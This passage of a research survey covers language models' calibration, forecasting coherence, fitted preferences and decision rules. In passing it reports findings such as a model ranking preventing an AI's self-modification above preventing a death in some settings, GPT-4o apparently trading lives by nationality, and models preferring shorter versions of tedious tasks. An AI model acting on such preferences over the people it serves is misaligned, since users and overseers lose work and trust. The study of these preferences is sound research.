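| Says 100% before rainy days and 0% before dry ones | 0 | 0 |
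| Says 90% before rainy days and 10% before dry ones | 0.10 | 0.01 |

The first two forecasters are perfectly calibrated, yet their forecasts differ by 50 percentage points every day. The third is miscalibrated but much more accurate than the first, and its forecasts are never more than 10 points from the second's. Calibration therefore doesn't imply agreement, and a miscalibrated forecaster can still be useful.

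A standard formula separates the ingredients of the Brier score. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, use it to analyse language models:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Reliability is the average squared gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so it measures miscalibration. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones. Uncertainty depends only on how often the events happen and is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 in the rain example. The first forecaster has a resolution of 0, and the other two have the maximum, 0.25.

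Forecasters are guaranteed to agree closely only if their accuracy is nearly perfect. The typical (root-mean-square) difference between two forecasters' probabilities can't exceed the sum of the square roots of their Brier scores. If both score 0.01, the limit is 0.1 + 0.1, or 20 percentage points. If both score 0.17, about the score of the best model Wang and colleagues tested, the limit is 82 points.

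### Early findings

In 2017, Chuan Guo and co-authors reported that modern neural networks that classify images were often badly overconfident. Researchers later found that some other image classifiers were well calibrated. In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and co-authors found that language models gave well-calibrated probabilities to the options in multiple-choice questions, and that larger models were better calibrated.

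Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, suggest that training habits explain the contrast. Developers of image classifiers mostly care about the share of images a network labels correctly, so they often keep training it after its probabilities on new images start to get worse. Developers of language models watch those probabilities closely and stop earlier.

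Several later studies also found better calibration in larger language models. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) tested whether a model's confidence behaves sensibly when the wording changes. It found only a mild improvement with size, and the trend varied across models and methods of measuring confidence.

### Why predicting the next word should produce calibration

A language model can word the same answer in many ways, such as "Paris" or "It's Paris" for the capital of France, so the probability of any one wording is not the model's confidence in the answer. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore sampled 50 responses to each question and grouped them by meaning. If 35 of them mean Paris, the model's confidence in Paris is 70%. A model is semantically calibrated if, across questions, its confidence in its most common answer matches how often that answer is right.

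Researchers tested models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on two sets of maths problems and two sets of factual questions. Nearly all the base models, which have only been through pretraining, were well calibrated when they answered directly in a word or a sentence.

Nobody had trained these models to know how confident they should be. But pretraining minimises log loss, which is high when a model gave a low probability to the text that actually came next. Suppose a model gives its favourite answer 70% on questions where that answer is right only 60% of the time. It could lower the combined probability of all wordings of that answer to 60% and raise the others in proportion. Its average loss would then change by

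0.6 × log₂(0.7/0.6) + 0.4 × log₂(0.3/0.4) = −0.033 bits per question.

Nakkiran and colleagues proved that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind would reduce its loss. To apply the theorem to real models, they assume that pretraining finds any improvement that is easy to learn. This assumption is plausible, but so far researchers have proved only weaker versions of it.

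The adjustment is easy to learn only if the model can estimate, before writing its first word, how likely it is to give each answer. It doesn't need to know which answer is correct, so it doesn't have to be large to be well calibrated. A small model that knows few capitals can still spread its probability over several guesses. Among base models that answered directly, calibration error showed no correlation with accuracy, and even models with under a billion parameters were well calibrated.

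The researchers also tested the condition itself by training a small add-on for each of several Qwen2.5 models to predict the spread of the model's answers from the question alone. The models whose answer spread was easier to predict were also better calibrated.

Good calibration on short answers doesn't carry over to long texts. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) compared base models' uncertainty about each word they wrote with their average log loss on human text. The two should be equal, but the models' uncertainty grew as they wrote, probably because a model occasionally picks a word it hardly saw in training and must then continue from unfamiliar text. More training data helps little, because it also adds new rare words.

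Across models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the gap scaled roughly as model size to the power −0.05 for prose and −0.3 for code, where rare items make up less of the data. At those rates, a model 100 times larger would have a gap about a fifth smaller for prose and three-quarters smaller for code.

### How post-training and written reasoning can break it

Much post-training doesn't minimise log loss, so the argument for calibration no longer applies. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B. The base version and a version further trained on example responses, also with log loss, were fairly well calibrated. The third version, which was additionally trained to favour responses that human or AI judges preferred, was much worse calibrated. Across their experiments, post-trained models were often miscalibrated, usually through overconfidence.

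*Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied where the overconfidence arises. When the base and post-trained versions of a Llama model chose the same answer to an exam question, their layers processed the question similarly, but the post-trained version ended up more confident. When they chose different answers, their processing diverged sharply at a middle layer.

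Developers can remove much of this overconfidence with temperature scaling, a method that Guo and co-authors popularised. It divides a model's scores for the possible answers by a constant, the temperature, before converting them to probabilities. With two options and a temperature of 2, odds of 9 to 1 become odds of 3 to 1, so a probability of 90% falls to 75%, but the model's preferred answer stays the same. When Luo and colleagues fitted a temperature on questions with known answers, the ECE of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 10.8% to 1.5%, and that of Gemma-3-27B from 23.8% to 5.2%. Post-training had therefore distorted these models' confidence without removing its information about which answers were likely to be correct.

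However, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* that a temperature fitted on one kind of question often fails on another. For example, *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that the best temperature for Qwen2.5-7B was 0.97 on school science questions but 8.94 on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

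Written step-by-step reasoning can also make a model miscalibrated, because the model often can't predict its final answer in advance. Suppose a model solves a maths problem 50 times, reaches the same answer 30 times and makes various mistakes the other 20. Its confidence in that answer is 60%, even if its most common answer to such problems is almost always right. Nakkiran and colleagues found this kind of underconfidence in base models that reasoned about maths. Post-trained models that reasoned were underconfident on school-level problems but overconfident on harder ones.

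### Better calibration without better self-knowledge

Users often ask a model how sure it is. *Provable Limits* found that small models typically stated a confidence between 80% and 100%, regardless of model size or test. The larger ones were better calibrated only because their accuracy was closer to this range. For example, if a model always claims to be 90% sure, its ECE falls from 0.40 to 0.05 when its accuracy rises from 50% to 85%, but its stated confidence still doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. On a harder test where its accuracy is 50% again, its ECE would return to 0.40.

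*The Illusion of Certainty* (2026) found that leading models remained overconfident even as they became more capable. An 8-billion-parameter model trained for calibration was almost as well calibrated as much larger models, so a developer's choice of training can matter more than size.

### Forecasts of real events

Questions about future events make a good test because a model can't have memorised the answers. Wang and colleagues asked eight models 287 yes-or-no questions about events after 1 July 2026 and let them search only material published before that date. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 were almost equally accurate, with Brier scores of 0.173 and 0.181, but GPT-6 Astra was better calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.058 compared with 0.110. The weakest model, Qwen3.6-35B, did worse on both measures, with a Brier score of 0.233 and an ECE of 0.139. Searching reduced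 the ECE of every model except Qwen3.6-35B, whose ECE rose even though its accuracy improved.

In a bin with 29 forecasts, chance alone will usually keep the share of events that happen from exactly matching the average probability. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster that spread its forecasts evenly over the ten bins would have an ECE of about 0.06 on 287 questions, so GPT-6 Astra's calibration error is about as small as this test can detect.

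In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026), the best-calibrated of four models was the least accurate. Gemini had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.068, against 0.097 to 0.116 for Grok, ChatGPT and Claude, but the worst Brier score. With only 104 matches, a perfectly calibrated forecaster could easily have an ECE of about 0.08, so the differences in calibration may be noise.

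Without access to search, newer models don't always forecast better. Li and colleagues gave six older models questions from the prediction market Polymarket. On questions resolved after mid-2025, Qwen2.5-32B had a Brier score, where lower is better, 0.024 below that of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B. But four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, and Opus 4.6 did slightly worse than the older Opus 4.1. A constant forecast equal to the overall share of "yes" outcomes would have scored 0.216. They also cite a 2025 study in which leading models were systematically overconfident on 300 questions from Kalshi, another prediction market.

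Systems that can search and combine several models do much better. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. The comparison extrapolates from human forecasts collected in 2024. It also measures accuracy, which can improve through better resolution (separating events that happen from those that don't) without any change in calibration.

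Post-training can also improve calibration if it rewards good forecasts. In *Do Your Own Research* (2026), reinforcement learning on about 2,100 forecasting questions reduced the ECE of a small open-weight model from 0.185 to 0.128, lower than any of the leading commercial models in the comparison. The Brier score would be a suitable reward for such training because a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting the probability it believes, whereas a reward for picking the right answer gives no incentive to report uncertainty accurately.

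### Ten consistency checks

Incoherent probabilities always allow a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees the bookmaker a profit whatever happens. Researchers can therefore measure incoherence by calculating that profit, without waiting for the events to happen.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, generated sets of logically related questions and asked each one separately. Their ten checks cover different consequences of the laws of probability. For a question and its negation, with stated probabilities *p* and *q*, the guaranteed profit against a standard automated market maker is

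−2 log( √(*p*(1 − *q*)) + √((1 − *p*)*q*) ).

This profit is zero if *p* and *q* add up to 1. Probabilities of 50% and 60% give a profit of 0.010, which Paleka and colleagues used as the threshold for a violation. Probabilities of 89% and 1% also add up to ten points away from 100%, but they give a profit of 0.057, because errors near 0% and 100% are more costly in this market.

The table shows four of the checks and the violations by OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, on questions from forecasting platforms. The last two columns give the correlation between inconsistency and Brier score across forecasters. A positive correlation means that less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

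| Check | Requirement | Violations | Correlation, platform questions | Correlation, news questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | *P*(A) + *P*(not A) = 1 | 58% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | Same probability for both wordings | 56% | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | *P*(A) ≤ *P*(B) if A implies B | 27% | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Conditional | *P*(A) × *P*(B given A) = *P*(A and B) | 41% | 0.92 | 0.71 |

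The conditional check predicted forecasting accuracy better than MMLU, a general knowledge exam, did. MMLU error rates had correlations of only 0.55 and 0.38 with the Brier score. The negation check did not reliably predict accuracy, perhaps because a forecaster can pass it by answering 50% to every question.

Paleka and colleagues then tried to improve forecasts by making them more consistent. They asked GPT-4o-mini a question and its negation, and moved the two probabilities to the values a bookmaker would have used to profit from the inconsistency. Repeating this made the forecasts more consistent on negation, and a similar procedure worked for paraphrases. But it didn't reliably improve accuracy, or consistency on other checks. Coherence and accuracy can therefore be correlated across models even though making a given model more coherent doesn't reliably make it more accurate.

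### The largest guaranteed profit

Individual checks can miss an inconsistency that involves many events at once. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, instead search for the most profitable Dutch book against a whole set of forecasts. Let *p_i* be the model's probability for event *i*, and let *M_ij* be 1 if the event happens in outcome *j* and 0 otherwise. A bookmaker stakes *b_i* on each event, with a negative stake meaning a bet against it. The measure of incoherence is

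max over stakes *b* of [ min over outcomes *j* of Σ_*i* *b_i* (*M_ij* − *p_i*) ],

where the absolute values of the stakes add up to at most 1. The inner part is the bookmaker's profit in the worst outcome, and the outer part picks the stakes that make this as large as possible. It is a linear program, a type of problem that computers can solve exactly.

In one example, a model forecast a stock's next-day return, measured in standard deviations. It gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0 and 0.3833 to one between 0 and 1. These add up to 0.7833, but the model gave 0.8167 to a return between −1 and 1. A bookmaker can buy a third of a bet on each of the two parts for 0.2611 in total and sell a third of a bet on the whole range for 0.2722. If the return falls within the range, the bookmaker's winning bet covers what the bookmaker owes. Otherwise, no bet pays out. Either way,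 the bookmaker keeps about 0.011 per unit staked.

The same number is also the smallest *e* for which some coherent forecast lies within *e* of every stated probability. Here, raising the two parts by 0.011 each and lowering the whole by 0.011 makes the three probabilities consistent.

Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models on 100 stock-date pairs. They showed each model the stock's previous 60 daily returns and asked, in separate sessions, for the probability of each of 14 events the next day. The average guaranteed profit from betting against a model's probabilities ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Making Mistral's probabilities coherent would require changing at least one of them by about 20 percentage points on average. Brier scores varied much less, from 0.197 to 0.216.

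### Linked events and irrelevant remarks

Forecasts became less coherent when the events had more logical links. With GPT-OSS-120B, adding questions about what two stocks would do together raised the bookmaker's average profit by 0.0024, which was more than the entire profit in the basic test. Some increase is expected because extra questions give a bookmaker more possible bets, so Andrews and Sarkar also compared sets with the same number of events but different numbers of logical links. Forecasts for the sets with more links were still less coherent, by 0.0010 for two stocks and 0.0021 for two days.

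Irrelevant remarks in the prompt, such as the user mentioning a morning coffee or a phone battery at 70%, had an even larger effect. Most of the seven remarks tested made the forecasts significantly less coherent, and irrelevant context could raise incoherence about tenfold. The largest increases in incoherence came from an expression of optimism and from a user who admitted knowing little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of around 70%. A relevant news headline about the company also made the forecasts less coherent, but a summary of how often past returns had fallen into each range made them more coherent.

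Random variation explains little of this incoherence. GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer in all five attempts 95% of the time, and averaging the attempts reduced the incoherence only modestly. It almost disappeared when Andrews and Sarkar asked about all 14 related events in one prompt, but in everyday use, questions often come one at a time.

### What the correlation shows about scale

Across the 15 models, the rankings by coherence and by Brier score had a rank correlation of 0.91, which is good evidence that the more coherent models in this test also tended to forecast better. The correlation doesn't show that larger or more capable models are more coherent. The most coherent model was GPT-OSS-120B, which OpenAI released in August 2025, even though the test included much newer and stronger models, such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

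Part of the correlation is also mathematically unavoidable. By de Finetti's accuracy argument, moving an incoherent forecast to the nearest coherent one reduces its squared error whatever the outcome. With 14 events and an average guaranteed profit of 0.199, the Brier score must improve by at least 0.199² / 14, or about 0.003, which is roughly a seventh of the range between the best and worst models.

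As in other comparisons of existing models, the trend could also be due to differences in training, or in how much each model reasoned by default. Some models had probably learned from text written after the dates in question, which could have improved their Brier scores. The result might also depend on the prompt, because Andrews and Sarkar have not shown that the models would rank the same way with other prompts.

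Developers could also train models for coherence directly. Andrews and Sarkar suggest using guaranteed profit as a training signal because it can be calculated without knowing outcomes. They calculated it even for stock returns ten years ahead. But developers would also have to reward accuracy, because coherent forecasts can still be badly wrong.

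## Do models' preferences become more coherent and more alike?

A model's preferences are coherent if its choices fit a single ranking or utility function. Researchers measure this in language models by collecting thousands of choices between pairs of options and checking whether one set of utilities can explain them. In this work, a model "prefers" an option if it tends to choose it, whether or not it wants anything.

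### Fitting utilities to choices

Suppose a model chooses between three gifts, two at a time. It picks a parrot over a kayak, a kayak over a piano, and a parrot over a piano. Utilities of 3 for the parrot, 2 for the kayak and 1 for the piano fit all three choices. If it picks the piano over the parrot instead, its choices form a cycle. The parrot's utility would have to be higher than the kayak's, the kayak's higher than the piano's, and the piano's higher than the parrot's. No numbers meet all three conditions, so any ranking gets at least one of the choices wrong.

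Models often answer the same question differently from one attempt to the next, so researchers record how often each option wins. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, fitted a Thurstonian model, in which an option's utility varies around an average μ with a variance σ². The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is then

*P*(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (μ_*x* − μ_*y*) / √(σ_*x*² + σ_*y*²) ),

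where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose every variance is 0.5, so that the square root equals 1. If the parrot beats the kayak 84% of the time and the kayak beats the piano 84% of the time, both gaps in average utility are 1. The parrot should then beat the piano with probability Φ(2), or 98%. If the piano actually beats the parrot 84% of the time, the best fit gives all three gifts the same utility and predicts 50% for every pair, which is badly wrong each time. How well fitted utilities predict a model's choices is therefore a measure of its preference coherence.

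### Fewer cycles in larger models

Mazeika and colleagues tested 23 language models on 500 outcomes, ranging from receiving a pet parrot to AI systems gaining the right to own property. They asked about each pair in both orders, because many models favour whichever option comes first. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of triples of outcomes formed a cycle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Tossing a coin for each pair would produce cycles in 25% of triples, since two of the eight possible patterns are cycles. Larger models also chose more decisively, and fitted utilities predicted their choices more accurately.

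Avoiding cycles is a weak requirement, though, because a model that always picked the option with the longer description would meet it. Mazeika and colleagues therefore also tested lotteries, such as a 50% chance of 100 dollars. Larger models gave each lottery a utility closer to its expected utility. This also held when the model had to work out the probabilities itself. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election was close to the average for the individual candidates. When a question had no fixed options, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

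Other tests find incoherence that checking for cycles misses. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) reports transitivity scores between 0.957 and 1.000 for choices between investment portfolios. But adding another portfolio changed the models' relative odds of choosing the original ones, even though those portfolios had not changed. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) used ladders of seven graded versions of an outcome. If a model prefers saving 100 people to saving 50, it should also choose 100 over some fixed alternative at least as often as it chooses 50. In general, the higher a model ranked a version within its ladder, the more often it chose that version over the alternative, but these choices often broke the exact order of the ranking.

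### Do larger models share the same values?

Mazeika and colleagues also compared the fitted utilities of different models by cosine similarity. More capable models had more similar utilities, even across model families. The researchers suggest that overlapping pretraining data drives this convergence. But they did not vary the training data, so similar post-training across developers could also be responsible.

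Part of the trend may come from larger models being less noisy, since an increase in coherence can look like convergence even when the models' values are no more alike. Suppose two small models have identical underlying values, but half of the variation in each one's fitted utilities is noise. Their utilities will correlate at only 0.5. If two larger models have the same values and no noise, their utilities will correlate at 1.

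Two models can also have similar rankings overall but disagree about the details. Nearly every model ranks saving a life above receiving money, and receiving money above owing it. Suppose 30 outcomes fall into three such categories of ten. If two models agree only on the order of the categories and rank the outcomes within each at random, their average rank correlation will be 0.89.

### Choosing a task and then doing it

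When a model states a hypothetical preference, such as for a parrot, its answer has no consequences. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, gave choices consequences by requiring models to start on whatever they chose. They tested 20 models from ten providers on questions in the style of the website Quora and on tasks from GDPval, a benchmark of professional work. To save money, they cut off the professional tasks after 300 tokens (short pieces of text), but the models didn't know this when they chose.

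| | Quora-style questions | Professional tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Options | 200 questions in 10 categories | 180 tasks in 9 sectors |
| Correlation of preference strength with capability | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Correlation of cycles with capability, without models that had a strong position bias | −0.60 | −0.25 (not significant) |
| Median agreement between models on categories or sectors | 0.79 | 0.53 |
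| Median agreement between models on single questions or tasks | 0.63 | 0.46 |

More capable models had stronger preferences and fewer cycles. Across all 20 models, the correlation between capability and cycles was −0.67 for questions. But some models strongly favoured the first or second option regardless of its content. Llama 3.3 70B favoured the first of two professional tasks by odds of 257 to 1. Since the order was random, such a model's choices between tasks are almost random and produce many cycles. When the models with the strongest position bias were excluded, there was no significant trend for professional tasks. Wang and colleagues consider the full results more representative, because choices that depend on position are also incoherent. That is reasonable as a description of behaviour, but the trend for professional tasks may then show only that more capable models have less position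 bias.

The models agreed more about which questions they preferred than about which professional tasks. They preferred explaining concepts and solving technical problems, and avoided ethical judgements and product recommendations. Among the professional tasks, they favoured scientific and technical work over real estate, but some pairs of models had almost unrelated rankings. Weaker models tended to agree with each other, as did stronger models. The weaker models therefore already had something in common, which doesn't fit a simple account in which models start out different and grow alike.

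One category of questions probably increased the models' agreement about which questions they preferred. Wang and colleagues first let models write about anything they liked, then wrote questions that called for similar texts. Nearly every model liked these "leisure" questions best. When models could write freely, they also wrote in much the same way, and an automatic classifier labelled 84% of their essays "contemplative". But when the researchers gave them free time with a computer and web access, their activities diverged. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro drew mathematical patterns, while GPT 5.4 read astronomy news.

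Models can also agree on preferences that developers probably didn't intend. Models were more likely to choose the shorter version of a task when the task was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, and this difference grew with capability. Wang and colleagues doubt that developers trained models to have this preference, because customers want AI to do tedious work. They had no purely pretrained models to compare, so they couldn't tell whether such preferences came from pretraining or post-training.

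### Preferences that don't act as incentives

We expect a person to work harder for a prize they strongly prefer to another. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether this is true of language models. They fitted utilities for seven models in four domains, including political policies and saving the lives of people of different nationalities. The utilities predicted 94% of the choices left out of the fitting.

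The models then produced essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. If an entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome from either the top or the bottom third of that model's own ranking. Three language models, which were not told the prizes, judged which of two entries was better. The researchers also tried other changes to the prompt and counted how many of the 28 combinations of model and task improved significantly.

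| Change to the prompt | Share of comparisons won by the changed version | Significant improvements |
|---|---|---|
| A prize the model ranks high instead of low | 51.2% | 0 of 28 |
| Added instruction to make a strong effort | 76.8% | 25 of 28 |
| "World-class" writer or translator instead of "skilled" | 61.2% | 10 of 28 |

The models could clearly have done better, so the lack of an effect isn't because they were already doing their best. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives didn't improve their work compared with no prize. Larger differences in utility didn't help either, nor did letting the models reason before writing essays. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of the prize ran from 48.7% to 53.6%, which rules out a large effect but not a small one.

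The models may have treated the prize as fictional or as irrelevant to how well an assistant should write. But they did respond to some prizes, since their entries won only 40.5% of comparisons with entries written for no prize when the sponsor would fund something harmful. Post-training against helping with harmful projects could explain this, even if the models have no general tendency to work for outcomes they prefer.

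Preferences fitted to a model's answers predict some of its other behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman cite a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched their advice about donations and their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found that fitted preferences mispredicted the outcomes of games, most consistently the models' own payoffs. A utility function therefore seems able to describe how a model answers one kind of question without describing what it pursues elsewhere. None of the seven models in Zhou and Ackerman's study was among the most advanced at the time, so newer ones might behave differently.

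### The same model in another setting

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) asked five models to compare the same 50 outcomes in five settings: a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay, a video blog and a plain question. The overall rankings were very similar, with an average correlation of 0.96 between settings, but 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two settings. As in the example with 30 outcomes, the overall correlation stays high because the categories keep roughly the same order.

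Some of the changes matter for safety. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing an AI's self-modification above preventing a death in six of seven world regions. It did so in two regions when writing for a video blog, and in no regions in the other settings.

Exchange rates between outcomes, such as how much money is worth one life, varied even more. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five settings was 2.47 times the lowest. Comparing the extremes of five estimates exaggerates the instability, and two settings typically differed by a factor of 1.55. Ratios also swing widely when one of the utilities is close to zero. Even so, estimates such as Mazeika and colleagues' that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life need to be reported with the setting used.

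Changing the setting had a much larger effect than rewording the question. When Llama-3.3-70B ranked countries on traits such as culture and life expectancy, 37% of comparisons between settings showed a significant difference, compared with 10% for paraphrases and 5% for changes in sampling randomness. Chance alone would produce about 5%.

Models may be writing what they expect a Reddit post or a school essay to say, rather than changing what they prefer. Trhlik and colleagues didn't distinguish between these explanations. Either way, all five models ranked countries of the Global South relatively higher in a video blog, and those of the Global North relatively higher when answering a plain question. Models can therefore respond to some settings in similar ways even if they don't share a fixed ranking.

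### One ranking or several?

Cycles can also arise from combining several coherent rankings, as the Marquis de Condorcet showed for elections in the eighteenth century. Suppose a model uses each of three rankings a third of the time: parrot, kayak, piano; kayak, piano, parrot; and piano, parrot, kayak. Its choices overall then form a cycle, in which the parrot beats the kayak, the kayak beats the piano, and the piano beats the parrot, each two-thirds of the time.

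Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, looked for such mixtures in seven open-weight models. The models compared jokes, city populations, the half-lives of atoms, and people whom a runaway car might kill. If a model has one noisy ranking, and it picks A over B and B over C at least half the time each, it should pick A over C at least as often as it makes either of those choices. Nearly all combinations of model and task broke this rule more than noise could explain, even with the wording and order of the options held fixed.

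This test assumes that all options are equally noisy, whereas the Thurstonian model of Mazeika and colleagues lets the noise vary between options. An option with a very uncertain utility could beat a middling option 51% of the time and a weak one 65% of the time, while the middling option beats the weak one 92% of the time. These rates break the rule even though the options have a single ranking and form no cycle. Cycles are stronger evidence of incoherence, and GPT-OSS 20B showed one. It tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

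A mixture of up to five rankings usually predicted held-out choices at least as well as a single ranking did, and often better. The single ranking came from the Bradley–Terry model, which also assumes the same amount of noise for every option, so a more flexible single ranking might do better and shrink the mixture's advantage. A single ranking was enough for some models, including Gemma 4 31B on every task except jokes.

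Several rankings don't necessarily mean several sets of values, since mixtures of rankings also appeared for factual questions. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver, the 19th largest US city, third in two of its rankings of city size and 41st in its main one, which looks like confusion about Denver. For the moral dilemmas, the mixtures could reflect the conflicting opinions of the people who wrote the training text. Human answers to these dilemmas also split, with the most common ranking (59% weight) protecting children and pregnant women and another (26%) protecting doctors and executives.

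Gemma 4 31B's ranking had a correlation of 0.68 with the most common human ranking, but only 0.06 with the combined ranking of Gemma 3 12B, an earlier and smaller model from the same developer. Chawla and colleagues also found pairs of models that disagreed on average but shared one of their component rankings. Comparing only the averages can therefore hide both similarities and differences.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

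Even a model with stable preferences may not act on them reliably. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied this by giving models the same task at least 30 times and splitting their error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far a model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around their average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance.

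| Model's answers | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 13 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0% |
| 7 half the time, 13 half the time | 0 | 9 | 9 | 100% |
| 10 half the time, 14 half the time | 4 | 4 | 8 | 50% |

For multiple-choice questions, the researchers applied the same idea to the probabilities a model gives to the options. For programming tasks, they recorded which tests a model's code passed.

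Error-incoherence rose with reasoning length in Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. It also rose with the number of actions on programming tasks. Models reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty could explain the increase. The post *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the main experiment doesn't establish the paper's conclusion. Hägele and colleagues partly answer this by also comparing attempts at the same question. The longer half of the attempts had clearly higher error-incoherence but was about as accurate as the shorter half.

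But when the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly in every model except Sonnet 4. So longer reasoning probably doesn't cause inconsistency by itself. A model may reason for an unusually long time because it has already taken a confusing path. A larger budget also gives it more chances to notice mistakes.

Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on both easy and hard questions. Their error-incoherence fell on easy questions but tended to rise on the hardest ones, although that trend was noisy. Error-incoherence can rise even when answers become less scattered, because it is the share of error that comes from variance. For example, if bias² falls from 0.30 to 0.10 and variance from 0.10 to 0.06, the error falls from 0.40 to 0.16, but error-incoherence rises from 25% to 38%.

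The same thing happened when Hägele and colleagues trained small transformers to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As network size increased, bias (systematic error) fell faster than variance (inconsistent error).

Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AI fails at complex tasks, its failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Critics object to their measure of incoherence. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* points out that the measure would rate a model with a tiny variance and an even tinier bias as highly incoherent, and a rock as perfectly coherent. A second critique, *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, accepts the basic finding but argues that the measure combines failures with different causes and remedies.

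A model can have a large bias because it has learned a false fact, even if it doesn't have a wrong goal. For example, a model that always names Sydney as the capital of Australia has a large bias on that question. Splitting a model's errors into bias and variance therefore shows how repeatable they are, but is much weaker evidence of what the model is trying to achieve.

### Why coherent choices can lead to inconsistent actions

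Preference coherence and error-incoherence measure different things, so a model can score high on both. Studies of preferences usually combine many short answers, which averages out random variation. If a model chooses careful work over a quick fix 95% of the time, its fitted utilities will show a clear and stable preference. But if a programming task requires 50 independent choices of this kind, the model will choose careful work every time in only about 8% of attempts.

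Small deviations can also add up. If each step pushes a project off course by a random amount, the typical deviation after 100 steps is ten times that of a single step. But if the model removes half of the accumulated deviation at each step, the typical deviation levels off at about 1.15 times that of a single step, however long the task. Hägele and colleagues likewise expect variance to accumulate unless something corrects it. They tested only models from 2025, and newer ones may be better at correcting themselves.

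The setting also changes during a long task, as the model's prompt fills with its own plans, error messages and earlier decisions. If writing a Reddit post is enough to change a model's choices, this growing record may change them too. The same model could then develop different priorities in two attempts that differed slightly at the start, though none of these studies tested this directly.

Preferring an outcome also doesn't give a learner the skill to bring it about. A chess beginner may always prefer winning to drawing and drawing to losing, but still play a different bad move each time the same position comes up. Hägele and colleagues make the related point that language models have no built-in tendency to act as optimisers and must learn to do so. Training can teach a model to rank outcomes long before it teaches the model to work reliably towards the ones it prefers.

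Combining several attempts can reduce this inconsistency. When Hägele and colleagues averaged o4-mini's answers, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of attempts, while the bias stayed the same. If bias² and variance start equal, averaging eight attempts reduces error-incoherence from 50% to 11%. This works for exam questions, but an agent can't average away an action it has already taken, such as sending an email or deleting a file.

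## Do capable models settle on the same decision rules?

Two agents with the same beliefs and preferences can choose differently if they use different decision rules. The leading rules lead to the same choice in most everyday cases, so researchers compare them on unusual cases in which a choice is evidence about something it can't influence. Researchers test language models by asking which rule a model endorses, by asking what it would do in an imagined case, or, less often, by having it play a game for points. The same model can seem to follow different rules on different kinds of tests.

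### Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, a person faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box. The person can take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). A highly accurate predictor has already put $1 million in the opaque box if it predicted one-boxing, or left it empty if it predicted two-boxing.

Someone following causal decision theory (CDT) chooses the act with the best expected effects. The predictor has already filled the opaque box or left it empty, so nothing the person does now can change its contents. If the box is full with probability *q*, one-boxing gives *q* × 1,000,000 dollars on average, and two-boxing gives *q* × 1,000,000 + 1,000 dollars. Two-boxing is better by 1,000 dollars whatever *q* is, so someone following CDT takes both boxes.

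Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule of choosing the act with the highest expected value, conditional on choosing it. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the expected payoff is 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000 dollars for one-boxing and 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 11,000 dollars for two-boxing. An agent following EDT therefore one-boxes.

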